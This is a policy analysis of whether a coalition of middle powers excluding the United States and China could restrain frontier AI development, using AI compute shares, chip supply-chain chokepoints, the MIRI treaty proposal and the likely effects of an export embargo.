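# Could a coalition without the United States or China restrain AI development?

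## Where advanced AI is built and what it depends on

Capability restraint means deliberately slowing, steering or stopping the development of more capable AI to allow more time for work on making it safe. Its advocates worry most about superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all important tasks. Restraint can mean halting development beyond some level, or only delaying it by months or years. Most plans for either give a leading role to the United States, China or both, because companies in these two countries build the most advanced systems.

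Other states might try to restrain AI development through a third-country coalition, a group of states that includes neither the United States nor China. Its most likely members are middle powers, states with significant economic, technical or military weight that are not superpowers, such as Japan, Germany, South Korea, India or the United Kingdom. Such a coalition would be sufficient if it could bring about restraint even if both the American and Chinese governments refuse at first. Whether it could do so depends heavily on who holds and who makes the hardware behind AI.

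### Why restraint proposals act on compute

Training an advanced AI model takes skilled people, data, good methods and a great deal of compute, the processing power that AI runs on. People can copy data and methods for almost nothing and send them across borders unnoticed, but compute comes from chips, which have to be manufactured, shipped, installed and cooled. In *Artificial Intelligence*, an economic study of the supply chain, Akimitsu (2026) cites earlier work by Sastry and colleagues on why this physical basis makes compute unusually easy to govern. Outsiders can detect it, suppliers can deny it to a particular buyer, inspectors can measure it, and very few firms make the chips.

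Large AI projects are easy to detect because of their scale. A single AI chip at full load draws about 1,000 watts, roughly as much as a microwave oven, and the most ambitious projects need tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* by Epoch AI, a research institute that maintains public databases on AI hardware. Chips and computing time also account for 54 to 62 per cent of all spending at the leading AI companies that publish a breakdown.

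Governments already regulate AI through the computing power it requires. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and several governments impose requirements on models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. This approach becomes less effective over time because algorithmic progress lowers the computing power needed for a given level of capability.

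### How much compute there is, and who has it

The usual unit of AI computing power is the H100-equivalent, named after a chip from the American company Nvidia that was the most common AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, so one Google TPUv7 chip counts as about 2.3 H100s. Real performance can differ from these rated figures.

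The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports that the world's AI chips totalled more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026 and alone drew more than ten gigawatts of power. Cooling and other equipment roughly double that draw. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future with AI, puts the capacity of all AI data centres at about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026.

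Total AI computing capacity is growing fast, though more slowly than before. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, put average growth since 2022 at 3.3-fold a year. Li's newer figure, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, is 2.6-fold, which would bring the total to about 40 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. At that rate, about three-fifths of all AI compute is less than a year old. So although the installed base, meaning the chips already delivered and running, is large, it is small compared with what factories will ship over the next two years if nobody interferes. Europe 2031 projects that growth will slow further, to 1.25-fold a year by 2031, mainly because the machines that print the most advanced chips are in short supply.

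Estimates of each country's share of AI compute differ because they count different things. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, the newest, combines customs records with figures for China's own production to estimate where chips ended up. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) sorts known computing clusters by location. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* credits each chip to the company that owns it, regardless of where the chip is or who rents it. On that basis, it found that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held most of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

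| What the estimate counts | United States | China | Everyone else | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where chips have gone since 2022, by computing power | 72% | about 10% | about 18% | Epoch AI |
| Location of known clusters, 2025 | about 75% | 15% | about 10% | *Trends in AI Supercomputers* |
| Owner of the chips | 71% for the five largest firms alone | about 5% by computing power, 11.5% by electrical power | no separate figure | Epoch AI; Europe 2031 |

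China's share varies the most between counts. Chinese chips need more electricity for the same work, so China's share more than doubles when measured in gigawatts. The ownership figures also leave out smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, and the middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of the country's total. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the figures for Chinese clusters as lower bounds because little about China's computing infrastructure is public.

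*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) puts the combined US and Chinese share of AI compute at about 90 per cent. The count by location gives the same figure, but the count of where chips have gone since 2022 gives 82 per cent. The American share of recent additions is higher, at 78 per cent of newly acquired compute in the first half of 2026, according to a Taiwanese news report on the same import data, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). With China's share near 10 per cent, 90 per cent is a fair estimate for compute being added now but slightly too high for the accumulated total.

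The rest is scattered across other countries. Europe has about 5 per cent, and older supercomputing countries such as the United Kingdom, Germany and Japan play marginal roles. Europe 2031 forecasts that the share outside the United States, China and Europe will reach about 11 per cent by the end of the decade, because of very large projects in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil. A country may not have sole control over a data centre on its soil. The Emirati firm G42, for instance, will build the planned five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi and then operate it in partnership with several American companies, according to Epoch AI.

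### Where the leading models come from

The best models come from the United States and China, with the United States ahead. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2, from the American company Anthropic, set a record of 174 on Epoch AI's index of general capability, which combines results from many tests. The previous high was 169, set by GPT-6 Astra from OpenAI, another American company (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Chinese companies such as Moonshot and Alibaba lead in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

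Woodward and Rogoyski describe a test that gives some idea of the gap between Chinese and American models. In July 2026, British and American government institutes had AI models try to break into a simulated corporate network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about twenty hours. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, reached step 17 on average, and the leading American models reached step 28.5. The test covered only one skill at one time, and Woodward and Rogoyski judge that the gap is narrowing.

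In *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, Poleg added up the estimated training compute of the models in Epoch AI's database of notable systems and found that the United States and China account for nearly all of it. The database is selective, so it is weak evidence about smaller national efforts, but it would include a leading model built by a middle power.

Other countries use American models on terms that the US government can change. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. The company could not quickly tell foreign users from domestic ones, so it switched the models off for everyone, including businesses and government users in allied countries.

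### How an AI chip is made

The first step in making an AI chip is designing it. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon in the United States and Huawei in China design most of the world's AI chips, and Nvidia's chips provide over 66 per cent of the computing capacity in use. Designing a chip takes a year or longer at companies with tens of thousands of employees, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. The result is a set of files that describe the chip's physical layout in detail.

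Nobody can lay out an advanced AI chip by hand. Designers use electronic design automation, software for laying out a chip and checking that it will work, and they license ready-made blocks of circuitry instead of designing every part themselves, as IAPS's *Introduction to AI chip making in China* explains. Two American firms, Synopsys and Cadence, lead the software market, and a unit of Germany's Siemens is third. The best-known licensor of circuit blocks is Arm, in Britain.

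The files then go to a fabrication plant, or fab, whose capabilities depend on its machines. The most complex machines do lithography, which uses light to project the circuit pattern onto a silicon disc called a wafer. Only ASML, a company in the Netherlands, makes machines that use the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light needed for the finest patterns. These machines can weigh 165 tons each and print features smaller than a virus. The tools for etching, coating and inspection come mainly from American and Japanese firms.

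The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes almost all leading AI chips, including those designed by Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD. Most of its plants are in Taiwan, though it is investing heavily in new ones in Arizona, Japan and Germany. Huawei is the main exception. It built up a separate manufacturing chain after American export controls restricted its access to TSMC, but Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

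A processor is of little use if data reach it too slowly, so each AI chip also carries high-bandwidth memory, which is stacks of memory chips right beside the processor. This memory is the AI chip's most expensive component. The South Korean firms SK Hynix and Samsung and the American firm Micron make most of it. In late 2025, its supply was perhaps the tightest limit on how many AI chips the industry could produce.

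The memory makers ship their stacks to TSMC, which uses advanced packaging to join memory and processor into one finished unit. Akimitsu reports that a single firm does close to ninety per cent of this work. So much of it happens in Taiwan that Epoch AI's researchers could use customs records to trace where the world's AI chips go.

Assemblers then build the chips into servers, which go into data centres, mostly in the United States. The largest data centre is SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 per cent of Colossus 2's computing capacity. Many AI developers own none of this infrastructure. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google.

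### Concentration in making and in using

Akimitsu compares the stages using the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squared market shares of all firms in a market. A monopoly scores 10,000, and American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. The use of leading AI models scores about 1,150 and cloud computing 1,410. High-bandwidth memory scores 4,174, advanced packaging 8,100 and leading-edge lithography 10,000. The low scores for models and cloud computing are consistent with the national shares above, because the index measures concentration among firms, and a dozen competing providers can all be based in two countries.

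The United States and China hold nearly all the advanced models and some eighty to ninety per cent of the compute, but the stages of chip production with the fewest suppliers are largely elsewhere. Lithography takes place in the Netherlands, fabrication and packaging in Taiwan, and most memory production in South Korea. Each stage is a chokepoint, with so few suppliers that one of them can halt the later stages. Akimitsu adds that the danger at a chokepoint is losing the input altogether, and that a higher price would matter little because each input is a small part of the final cost.

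American firms lead in chip design and design software and make some of the memory and chipmaking tools. American law also claims authority over many foreign goods that depend on American technology. China dominates mineral refining, an earlier stage of the supply chain. Production of gallium, a metal used in semiconductors, scores about 9,800 on the same index because China has a near-monopoly.

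A government does not automatically control a chokepoint inside its borders. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) breaks the chain into 137 elements and records separately where a supplier has its headquarters and where it produces. Swiss companies appear at nine points in the chain, but only one of those activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnam has the reverse pattern, since its companies appear at one point but four are located on its territory. The same distinction applies to TSMC, a Taiwanese company that is building plants in Arizona. Liu and Turobov caution that neither the location of a company's headquarters nor that of its production establishes government control by itself.

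## The assumption that such a coalition would not be enough

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes on his own behalf, considers how governments might slow AI down in his essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026). He finds the international case hardest because no world government exists to regulate companies in rival states. He says international efforts could range from voluntary participation by every country to one country becoming powerful enough to impose restraint on all the others.

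Carlsmith considers it a key question whether the United States and China would both sign up, or whether a coalition with one of them would have to press the other. He cites a coalition of democracies proposed by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as an example of pressure. His example of cooperation is a treaty that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, drafted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

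Other states might also pressure the United States and China at the same time. Carlsmith sets this possibility aside in a footnote: "Here I'm assuming that a coalition involving neither wouldn't be enough." He gives no argument for the assumption.

### The argument behind the assumption

A plausible argument for Carlsmith's assumption has four premises:

1. Nearly all development of frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day, takes place in the United States and China.
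2. Other states cannot make law in either country.
3. They can therefore restrain frontier development only by coercing or persuading the two powers.
4. Their means of doing so are weaker than the two powers' interest in continuing and ability to retaliate.

If all this is true, a third-country coalition cannot bring about restraint that both powers refuse.

Frontier development is currently concentrated, as Poleg's count of training compute showed. This could change if developers moved their largest projects abroad.

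A Dutch or South Korean parliament cannot ban a training run in Texas, but it can set conditions for selling AI at home, and a company that wants to keep that market may change how it develops its models everywhere. Observers call this the Brussels effect, because the European Union has influenced foreign companies this way. Leicht argues in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that this effect is weakening. The EU has repeatedly delayed enforcement of its AI Act, and he expects any developer to ask the US government for help if it finds a rule too burdensome. He thinks such rules work best when mid-level officials can settle them quietly, and AI now attracts too much political attention for that.

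The claim that other states must coerce or persuade the two powers is less secure. A state that stops exporting chips or chipmaking machines acts entirely within its own territory. If the buyer cannot replace them, its AI development slows regardless of what its leaders want. Cutting off exports is coercive in the ordinary sense, but unlike a threat, it can work even if the other side does not give in. A coalition could therefore restrain development in both countries without changing either government's policy.

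Most of the argument depends on how strong the coalition would be compared with the United States and China, and this needs testing. Its relative strength depends on how much other states could disrupt AI development, how badly the two powers want to continue, and what they could do in return. It may also vary with the kind of pressure, since a country that can easily ignore a fine may have no substitute for a machine it can no longer import.

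Leicht defends the comparison more directly than Carlsmith does. He sees no way the US government would let another country dictate its AI policy. He argues that the issue is too polarised, that resistance is too easy a political win at home, and that Washington has strong strategic reasons to keep full control of AI development on its soil. He adds that European governments know they have to fear retaliation.

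Most of Leicht's evidence concerns regulation and diplomacy, such as the AI Act and a call at the United Nations for "red lines" on AI. Neither deprived an American or Chinese developer of anything it needed to train a model. He concedes that countries with substantial positions in the chip supply chain have "real leverage", but thinks using it would be "economically suicidal", though governments might still do so if the next few years went badly enough for them. This is a reason to doubt that they would use the leverage, but it does not show that it would fail. A proposal by the AI safety organisations Conjecture and ControlAI rejects Carlsmith's assumption and asks middle powers to press both superpowers. Leicht also thinks governments would be very unlikely to accept this proposal.

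The United States and China could also become less determined to continue. Carlsmith thinks political will for restraint might change drastically as AI affects more people's lives and evidence of its dangers accumulates. Pressure might sway a government that already had doubts, even if it would achieve nothing against one convinced that it must win.

### Four meanings of "enough"

Whether the coalition's means are too weak depends on its goal. The most demanding goal is for both the United States and China to stop developing more capable AI for as long as safety work requires, which Scher and colleagues think could be decades. If the two governments were unwilling, the coalition would have to keep up the pressure all that time. Withholding new hardware would probably not be enough, because both countries would keep the hardware they already had and could work on replacing the missing suppliers.

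Delaying AI development by some years is a much easier goal, because the coalition could succeed even if the United States and China eventually found a way round its restrictions. Carlsmith writes that even limited or temporary restraint can make a significant difference, and he expects the first few years of a pause to be the most valuable for safety research. He thinks a large coalition of nations could use controls on compute to prevent potentially world-ending AI for at least a few years, but he is much less hopeful about decades.

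That estimate presumably refers to a coalition that includes at least one of the two powers. But his footnote is in a passage about "sustained, effective global capability restraint". Even if other states could not achieve that, they might still be able to delay AI development.

A coalition could also be enough to prevent dangerous development everywhere except the United States and China. This would do little about the present danger, but it could matter a great deal if the two powers later reached an agreement. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without global enforcement, it would probably take a couple of years for the next closest developer to catch up. The joint pause could last longer if other states had already restrained their own developers. These are rough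 estimates based on 2025 data, and Scher and colleagues add that it is unclear how far the most advanced AI is from superintelligence.

Finally, the coalition might only need to bring in one of the two powers. Carlsmith takes seriously a coalition in which one power presses the other, and states that won over Washington or Beijing would create one. Since both governments refused at the start, this would also show that a third-country coalition can be sufficient. The coalition could concentrate on whichever government was easier to win over and would need to keep up the pressure only until that government joined. The other power might then be easier to persuade, since Carlsmith argues that each has more reason to hold back if it expects the other to do the same.

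### Restraint within members' own borders

Coalition members could stop AI development at home without anyone's permission. Carlsmith calls this "dropping out of the race". Those who drop out can put more of their resources into safety research, but the developers who remain pose the same danger as before.

If coalition members switched off their AI compute, they would barely slow the growth of the world's total. Suppose members hold a tenth of that total, roughly the share outside the United States and China in Epoch AI's May 2025 count of computing clusters. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, growing 3.3-fold a year, or about 10 per cent a month. Without the members' tenth, 15.4 million would remain, and the rest of the world would be back to the original total after about one month.

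If members hold a share *s* of the total, and the total grows by a factor *g* each year, the setback in years is ln(1/(1 − *s*)) / ln *g*. With *s* = 0.1 and *g* = 3.3, the setback is 0.088 years, or 32 days.

Newer data suggest a somewhat longer setback. Epoch AI estimates that about 18 per cent of chips since 2022 have gone to other countries, although no realistic coalition would include all of them. Growth may also be slowing. Epoch AI finds that quarterly additions to AI computing capacity have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. The table shows the setback if total capacity grew 2.5-fold a year, and if it grew 1.25-fold, the rate Europe 2031 projects for 2031.

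| Members' share of world compute | Setback at 3.3-fold growth | Setback at 2.5-fold growth | Setback at 1.25-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 months | 1.4 months | 5.7 months |
| 18% | 2.0 months | 2.6 months | 10.7 months |

If the rest of the world keeps growing at the same rate, it stays one month behind where the total would have been, so the setback does not build up.

Even this probably overstates the effect, because factories would keep making chips and sell the members' share to others. If members switched off their tenth and other countries bought all of the next year's output, world compute would reach 3.2 times its present level after twelve months instead of 3.3 times, a lag of about nine days. The leading developers would lose even less, since their largest data centres are in the United States and China. To slow the two powers, a coalition would have to use its exports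 to them, their access to its markets, or some other form of pressure.

### A treaty built around the two powers

The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues gives the United States and China the central role from the start. It would ban superintelligence until developers could build it safely. The ban would work mainly by limiting the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Members would have to ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and obtain approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The upper limit is strict even by the standards of 2025, when the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 had already used about four times as many operations.

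Members would also have to move any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into a monitored facility. They would restrict research as well, to slow algorithmic progress.

The United States and China would be the only initial members of the Executive Council, which would govern the agreement by consensus. The Council would appoint the head of the technical body that coordinates monitoring, and either country could veto that body's decisions. Any training run in a member state that is large enough to need approval would require written consent from both an American and a Chinese inspector at the site. Other member states could suggest amendments, but the Council would not have to adopt them. The Council's own amendments would take effect once its members agreed.

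Scher and colleagues allow for a larger Council and expect that states with significant power or specific leverage over AI may join it. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes the Council more tentatively, as "initially and perhaps ultimately" the United States and China.

The hypothetical path to adoption that Scher and colleagues sketch also begins with the United States and China. Their leaders first issue a joint declaration on responsible AI development. The two governments then exchange confidential information about their most important AI systems, and later test ways to check how chips are used. Other countries may take part in the early stages, but the two powers lead the negotiations. Scher and colleagues do not recommend this path as the best one.

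They think any viable agreement must include both the United States and China because the two lead in AI and will have an outsized say over "restrictions, supply, and research". They also expect that a coalition led by both would attract nearly all other states and could suppress dangerous development elsewhere. If they are right, a coalition with both countries would be enough, but one without them might be too, depending partly on what other states could withhold.

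In mid-2025, Scher and colleagues judged that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt. Both would therefore have to change their minds before agreeing to the treaty. MIRI suggests that this might happen if there is a crisis or near miss, if public support for regulation surges, or if policymakers come to understand the dangers better.

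A coalition without the United States or China could still use parts of the treaty. Article I denies non-members access to AI chips and manufacturing capabilities that could lead to superintelligence if nobody supervised their use. Article XII authorises action against anyone trying to build superintelligence, including non-members, starting with measures such as trade restrictions and allowing sabotage or military strikes as a last resort. If the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea adopted these articles, they could apply them to both the United States and China. The treaty's inspections would be far less useful, because they would cover only the small share of the world's AI compute located in member countries.

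### When some states stay outside

A common objection to the treaty is that countries outside it could still build superintelligence. MIRI argues in a post that "partial adoption is not a deal-breaker", but accepts that a holdout (a state that stays outside the agreement and continues the restricted activity) could do great harm. A holdout might build superintelligence, host secret research for member states, or attract researchers whose work is illegal at home. Its companies could also undercut firms in member states, giving those firms a reason to lobby against membership.

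MIRI proposes rewarding countries that join and penalizing those that don't. Members would get access to shared computing clusters for beneficial uses, and poorer countries would get help with costs. Holdouts would lose access to advanced chips and the machines that make them, and members would ban imports of their AI services. The chips that holdouts already had would gradually wear out or become obsolete.

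Members would also forbid their citizens and companies from assisting banned research anywhere, and share intelligence about suspicious projects. If a holdout still appeared to be moving towards superintelligence, members could escalate from sanctions to cyberattacks, and finally to seizing or disabling its hardware.

MIRI's case for partial adoption assumes that the United States and China would lead the coalition, joined by states that hold key parts of the chip supply chain, such as Taiwan and the Netherlands. MIRI also considers it vital that countries with very large numbers of advanced chips join, and expects most of them to do so because they depend heavily on trade and technology from the United States, China or both. Such a coalition would therefore cover most of the world's AI compute.

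Taiwan's membership would be difficult to arrange because of its delicate geopolitical position. Scher and colleagues suggest that it could declare itself bound by the treaty's principles without formally joining, as it has done with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Many of MIRI's methods would work poorly if the United States and China were the holdouts. More than four-fifths of the world's AI compute would lie outside the agreement. Neither country would have much use for the members' computing clusters, and many members would depend on the holdouts for trade and technology. A ban on American and Chinese AI services would deprive members of the best models. Researchers who wanted to continue banned work could move to the United States or China.

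MIRI cites North Korea as an example of how other countries can respond to a state that acquires dangerous technology. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons, and most of the world imposed severe sanctions. The sanctions did not stop the programme, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge, and North Korea is far weaker than either the United States or China.

MIRI's argument about hardware is stronger, because several chokepoints in chip production are in the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea. American and Chinese chips would also age. But MIRI assumes a coalition of the United States, China and their close allies when it concludes that outsiders would find it "virtually impossible" to make state-of-the-art AI hardware. A coalition without either country would have to contend with America's chip designers, toolmakers and memory producer, and with China's efforts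 to build its own supply chain.

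## Cutting off chips and chipmaking machines

Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and Germany have the most to withhold. Suppose all five stopped deliveries to the United States and China on the same day, and neither power could force them or their companies to resume. This is a generous assumption, because both powers can put pressure on these suppliers. The United States and China would keep the chips they already had, but new supply would depend on what each could make at home.

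### How soon each loss would hurt

Finished chips would run out first. TSMC makes most leading chips in Taiwan, so deliveries to American companies would largely stop within weeks. Chinese buyers would also lose access to chips such as Nvidia's H200, which TSMC makes. The United States approved exports of the H200 to China in January 2026, according to *Semiconductors*, an overview by MERICS, a German institute that studies China.

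Buyers probably have no large reserve of unused chips. On the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, told analysts that the company checks the progress of data centres to make sure its chips do not end up in storage. He also said packaging capacity was so tight that it was limiting his customers' growth.

Without Taiwanese packaging, many chips made in America would be left unfinished. When TSMC's Arizona plant produced its first wafers for Nvidia's Blackwell chips, only Taiwan had the packaging lines to finish them, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA to send Arizona Blackwell chips back to Taiwan for final assembly*. TrendForce reports that many Arizona chips were still going to Taiwan for packaging in June 2026.

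If a coalition cut off high-bandwidth memory, the the effect on AI chip production would take a few months to appear. A 2026 Epoch AI study of Huawei assumes five months between starting a memory wafer and finishing the AI chip that uses it. Unlike most inputs, though, memory is easy to stockpile. Chinese firms bought about 13 million stacks in late 2024, shortly before American export controls took effect, and Epoch AI expects the last of them to run out in 2026. With a few months' warning, Huawei thus gained an extra source of memory for nearly two years. A coalition that debated its embargo in public would give the United States and China the same opportunity to stockpile.

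Withholding chemicals is the quickest way to stop a chip factory that already has its machines. Before each exposure, the factory coats the wafer with photoresist, a light-sensitive liquid, and Japanese firms supply most of the advanced kinds. Photoresist spoils in storage, so a factory would probably have to stop within months without new deliveries. Chinese producers hold less than 1 per cent of their home market even for the photoresists used with older machines, according to AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (June 2026).

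Existing machines also need spare parts and engineers. Without them, output would decline gradually as machines broke down or drifted out of adjustment. Chinese fabs depend on ASML's older machines for every advanced chip China makes. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* describes how these fabs have prepared for a cutoff by hiring outside engineers and buying parts on the grey market. American plants have had less reason to prepare.

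A ban on new lithography machines would change almost nothing in the first year, because it limits only future factories. TSMC has finished the building for its second Arizona plant and is installing the machines, but it doesn't expect volume production until the third quarter of 2027, according to *台积电法说会*, 张's account of the company's October 2026 earnings call. Wei estimates that developing a new generation of chips, building capacity and reaching full output takes five to seven years in total.

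In Germany, Zeiss makes the mirrors for EUV machines in a subsidiary that works only with ASML, and Trumpf supplies the lasers. If Germany stopped these deliveries, the effect would take even longer to reach the United States and China, which would notice only once ASML had fewer machines and parts to sell. The German ban would add little while the Netherlands was also withholding machines, but it would be a useful safeguard if the Dutch government changed its mind.

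### What the United States could make alone

TSMC's first Arizona plant has been in volume production since the end of 2024, according to SemiWiki. PolicyRisk's *TSMC Fab 21 Phase 2 (Arizona)*, a third-party tracker whose figures are rough, puts the plant's output at 10,000 to 30,000 wafers a month. A wafer holds about 60 of the large pieces of silicon, called dies, used in Blackwell chips, and each chip needs two. If three-quarters of the dies worked, one wafer would yield about 22 chips. A plant making only these chips could then produce 2.6 million to 8 million a year. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million in 2026.

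This calculation overstates the plant's output of AI processors, because the plant also has other customers. Nvidia's newest chips also need a 3-nanometre process, which Arizona will not have until its second plant opens. (Such names label generations of technology, and smaller numbers mean denser circuits.) TrendForce reports that all five plants TSMC is bringing into production in 2026 for the generation after 3-nanometre are in Taiwan. Even so, the United States could probably make several million slightly older AI processors a year, though it would struggle to turn them into working products.

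Packaging is one reason. Amkor, an American packaging company, expects to begin production at a new Arizona campus in early 2028, according to In Business Phoenix's *TSMC-Amkor Deal Connects More of Arizona’s Chip Supply Chain*. TSMC plans its own packaging plant there by 2029. Both dates assume normal deliveries of equipment, and the main makers of the machines that bond, thin and cut chips include Dutch and Japanese firms such as Besi and DISCO. Intel has a rival packaging method, EMIB-T, which Wei welcomed as a way to relieve the shortage. But chip designers would have to adapt their products to it, and Intel would have to expand its packaging lines without the usual suppliers.

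Memory is probably the larger problem. Without SK Hynix and Samsung, the United States would depend on Micron, which has most of its advanced memory plants in Taiwan and Japan. An embargo by those two countries would also cut off much of Micron's output until the company could expand production at home. American designers could use slower, ordinary memory, as Huawei has, or put less memory in each chip. Nvidia is already considering the second option because of the current shortage. According to recent reports, versions of its planned Rubin Ultra chip could have as little as 192 gigabytes instead of the terabyte first expected.

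Intel has its own advanced fabs in the United States, and Samsung has been building one in Texas, but neither company makes leading AI chips in large numbers today. Wei says moving to a new manufacturer takes about five years, including the time to learn its technology, run test chips and reach full production. He has an obvious interest in giving a long estimate, and several American companies are already in talks with TSMC's rivals, which would shorten the wait. Relying on the Texas plant would also be difficult during a South Korean embargo, because a South Korean company would be running it.

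All of these plants rely on Dutch lithography machines and Japanese chemicals. The United States is better placed than China to replace them. It has three of the world's largest toolmakers, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, and Cymer, which supplies ASML's EUV light source, was American-owned until ASML bought it in 2013. Among American start-ups, xLight is working on new light sources and Substrate on X-ray lithography, but both are at an early stage, and no American firm makes optics to match Zeiss's. If cut off, the United States would have to rely for years on the EUV machines already in its fabs.

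### What China could make alone

China has spent years preparing for a cut-off, but it starts with much lower production of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make 1.5 million of them in 2026. Together they would have the computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s, less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's 23 million H100-equivalents. Even at the ends of Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges that most favour Huawei, it would reach only 6 per cent of Nvidia's total.

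Part of the gap comes from weaker chips. Huawei's best current chip has about half the computing power of an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Its manufacturer, the Chinese foundry SMIC, cannot buy EUV machines, so it makes fine patterns through repeated exposures on older machines. This process fits about 113 million transistors per square millimetre, half the density of the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips.

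In *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026), TechInsights doubts that SMIC's process can make data-centre chips at all. TechInsights took apart a Huawei phone and found that SMIC had successfully used the process to make the phone's processor. AI chips are much larger, and a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. Huawei has partly avoided this problem by shrinking the two dies in each AI chip from about 665 to about 400 square millimetres. TechInsights may therefore be too pessimistic about Huawei's chips, even if it is right about very large ones.

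Memory is the more immediate limit. Epoch AI estimated Huawei's 2026 output by adding up its sources of memory, so the same figures can be used to estimate how much Huawei could still produce under an embargo.

| Memory used | Huawei AI chips in 2026 | After a complete cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Lower-bandwidth memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | Production could continue |
| Foreign high-bandwidth memory, stockpiled or smuggled by 2025 | 430,000 | Stocks run out in 2026 |
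| Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 | Production could continue |
| High-bandwidth memory smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | Supply would largely end |

About 990,000 Huawei chips a year would remain, equivalent to about 500,000 H100s. Huawei makes about four-fifths of China's domestic AI compute, so the national total would be slightly higher. Most of the Huawei chips would be suited mainly to processing the text that users send to a model, because their low-bandwidth memory makes them much slower at generating answers.

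Output could grow as ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's largest memory maker, expands. Epoch AI uses forecasts that CXMT will devote 30,000 wafers a month to high-bandwidth memory by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Using only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei would then make about 1 million H100-equivalents a year, or 1 per cent of Nvidia's output.

Between 2026 and 2028, Nvidia's lead over Huawei in total computing power comes to depend less on memory supply and more on computing power per gigabyte. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei could get from Chinese suppliers, and its chips provide 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte, for a combined gap of about 200 to 1. By 2028 Nvidia's advantage in memory falls to 11 times, but its advantage per gigabyte rises to nine times, so the combined gap is still about 100 to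 1.

These ratios assume that Nvidia's production continues normally, but the embargo would stop most of it. Huawei's half a million H100-equivalents might then briefly exceed America's new supply, although the United States would still have far more chips already running.

The embargo would also slow CXMT and SMIC. Only 35 per cent of the equipment Chinese fabs bought in 2025 was domestic, according to Tom's Hardware. The share was above 40 per cent for etching and thin-film deposition tools, but 18 per cent for lithography machines, which were mostly for older chips and packaging. In Epoch AI's most optimistic case for 2030, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents, and China needs 18 times as much capacity for high-bandwidth memory as at the end of 2026. It is hard to see how China could build that without foreign machines.

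Huawei hopes to work around its lack of EUV machines by stacking two layers of circuits, and plans its first AI chip of this kind for 2030. Stacking requires precise bonding machines, which American export controls mostly do not cover. The leading suppliers are Besi in the Netherlands and EV Group in Austria. A five-member coalition could withhold Besi's machines but would need Austria's help to withhold EV Group's.

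### When China could make its own lithography machines

How long the embargo would hold China back depends mainly on two kinds of lithography machine. The older kind, immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, shines light through a thin layer of water to sharpen the pattern. With repeated exposures, these machines can make 7-nanometre chips, roughly SMIC's present level. Making much better chips on a large scale requires extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines.

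AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, bases its estimates of when China could produce 5-nanometre chips commercially with its own EUV machines on how long ASML needed. One method compares whole industries. Commercial work on EUV began with an American consortium in 1997, and TSMC first used EUV to make 5-nanometre chips in 2020, 23 years later. Counting 23 years from China's 2015 industrial plan gives 2038, and counting from 2021, when serious Chinese work began, gives 2044. A second method compares China's 2025 EUV prototype to the ASML machines it resembles, the demonstration models of 2006 to 2008, which came 12 to 14 years before commercial 5-nanometre production. This gives 2037 to 2039. The same two methods give dates between 2032 and 2038 for 7-nanometre production with Chinese immersion machines.

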